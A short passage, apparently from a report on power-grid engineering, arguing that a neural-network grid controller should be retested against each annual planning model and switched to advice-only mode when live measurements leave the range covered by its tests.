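The grid can also change while the controller stays the same. A new solar plant 200 miles away may not matter to a relay, which measures only local voltage and current, but a neural network that reads the whole grid may respond to it. That makes five years too long to wait before retesting. Planners update their models for each annual assessment, and the utility can rerun the controller's planning events on the updated models then. Between assessments, it can compare incoming measurements with the range covered in the tests and switch the controller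 to advice-only mode when they fall outside it.
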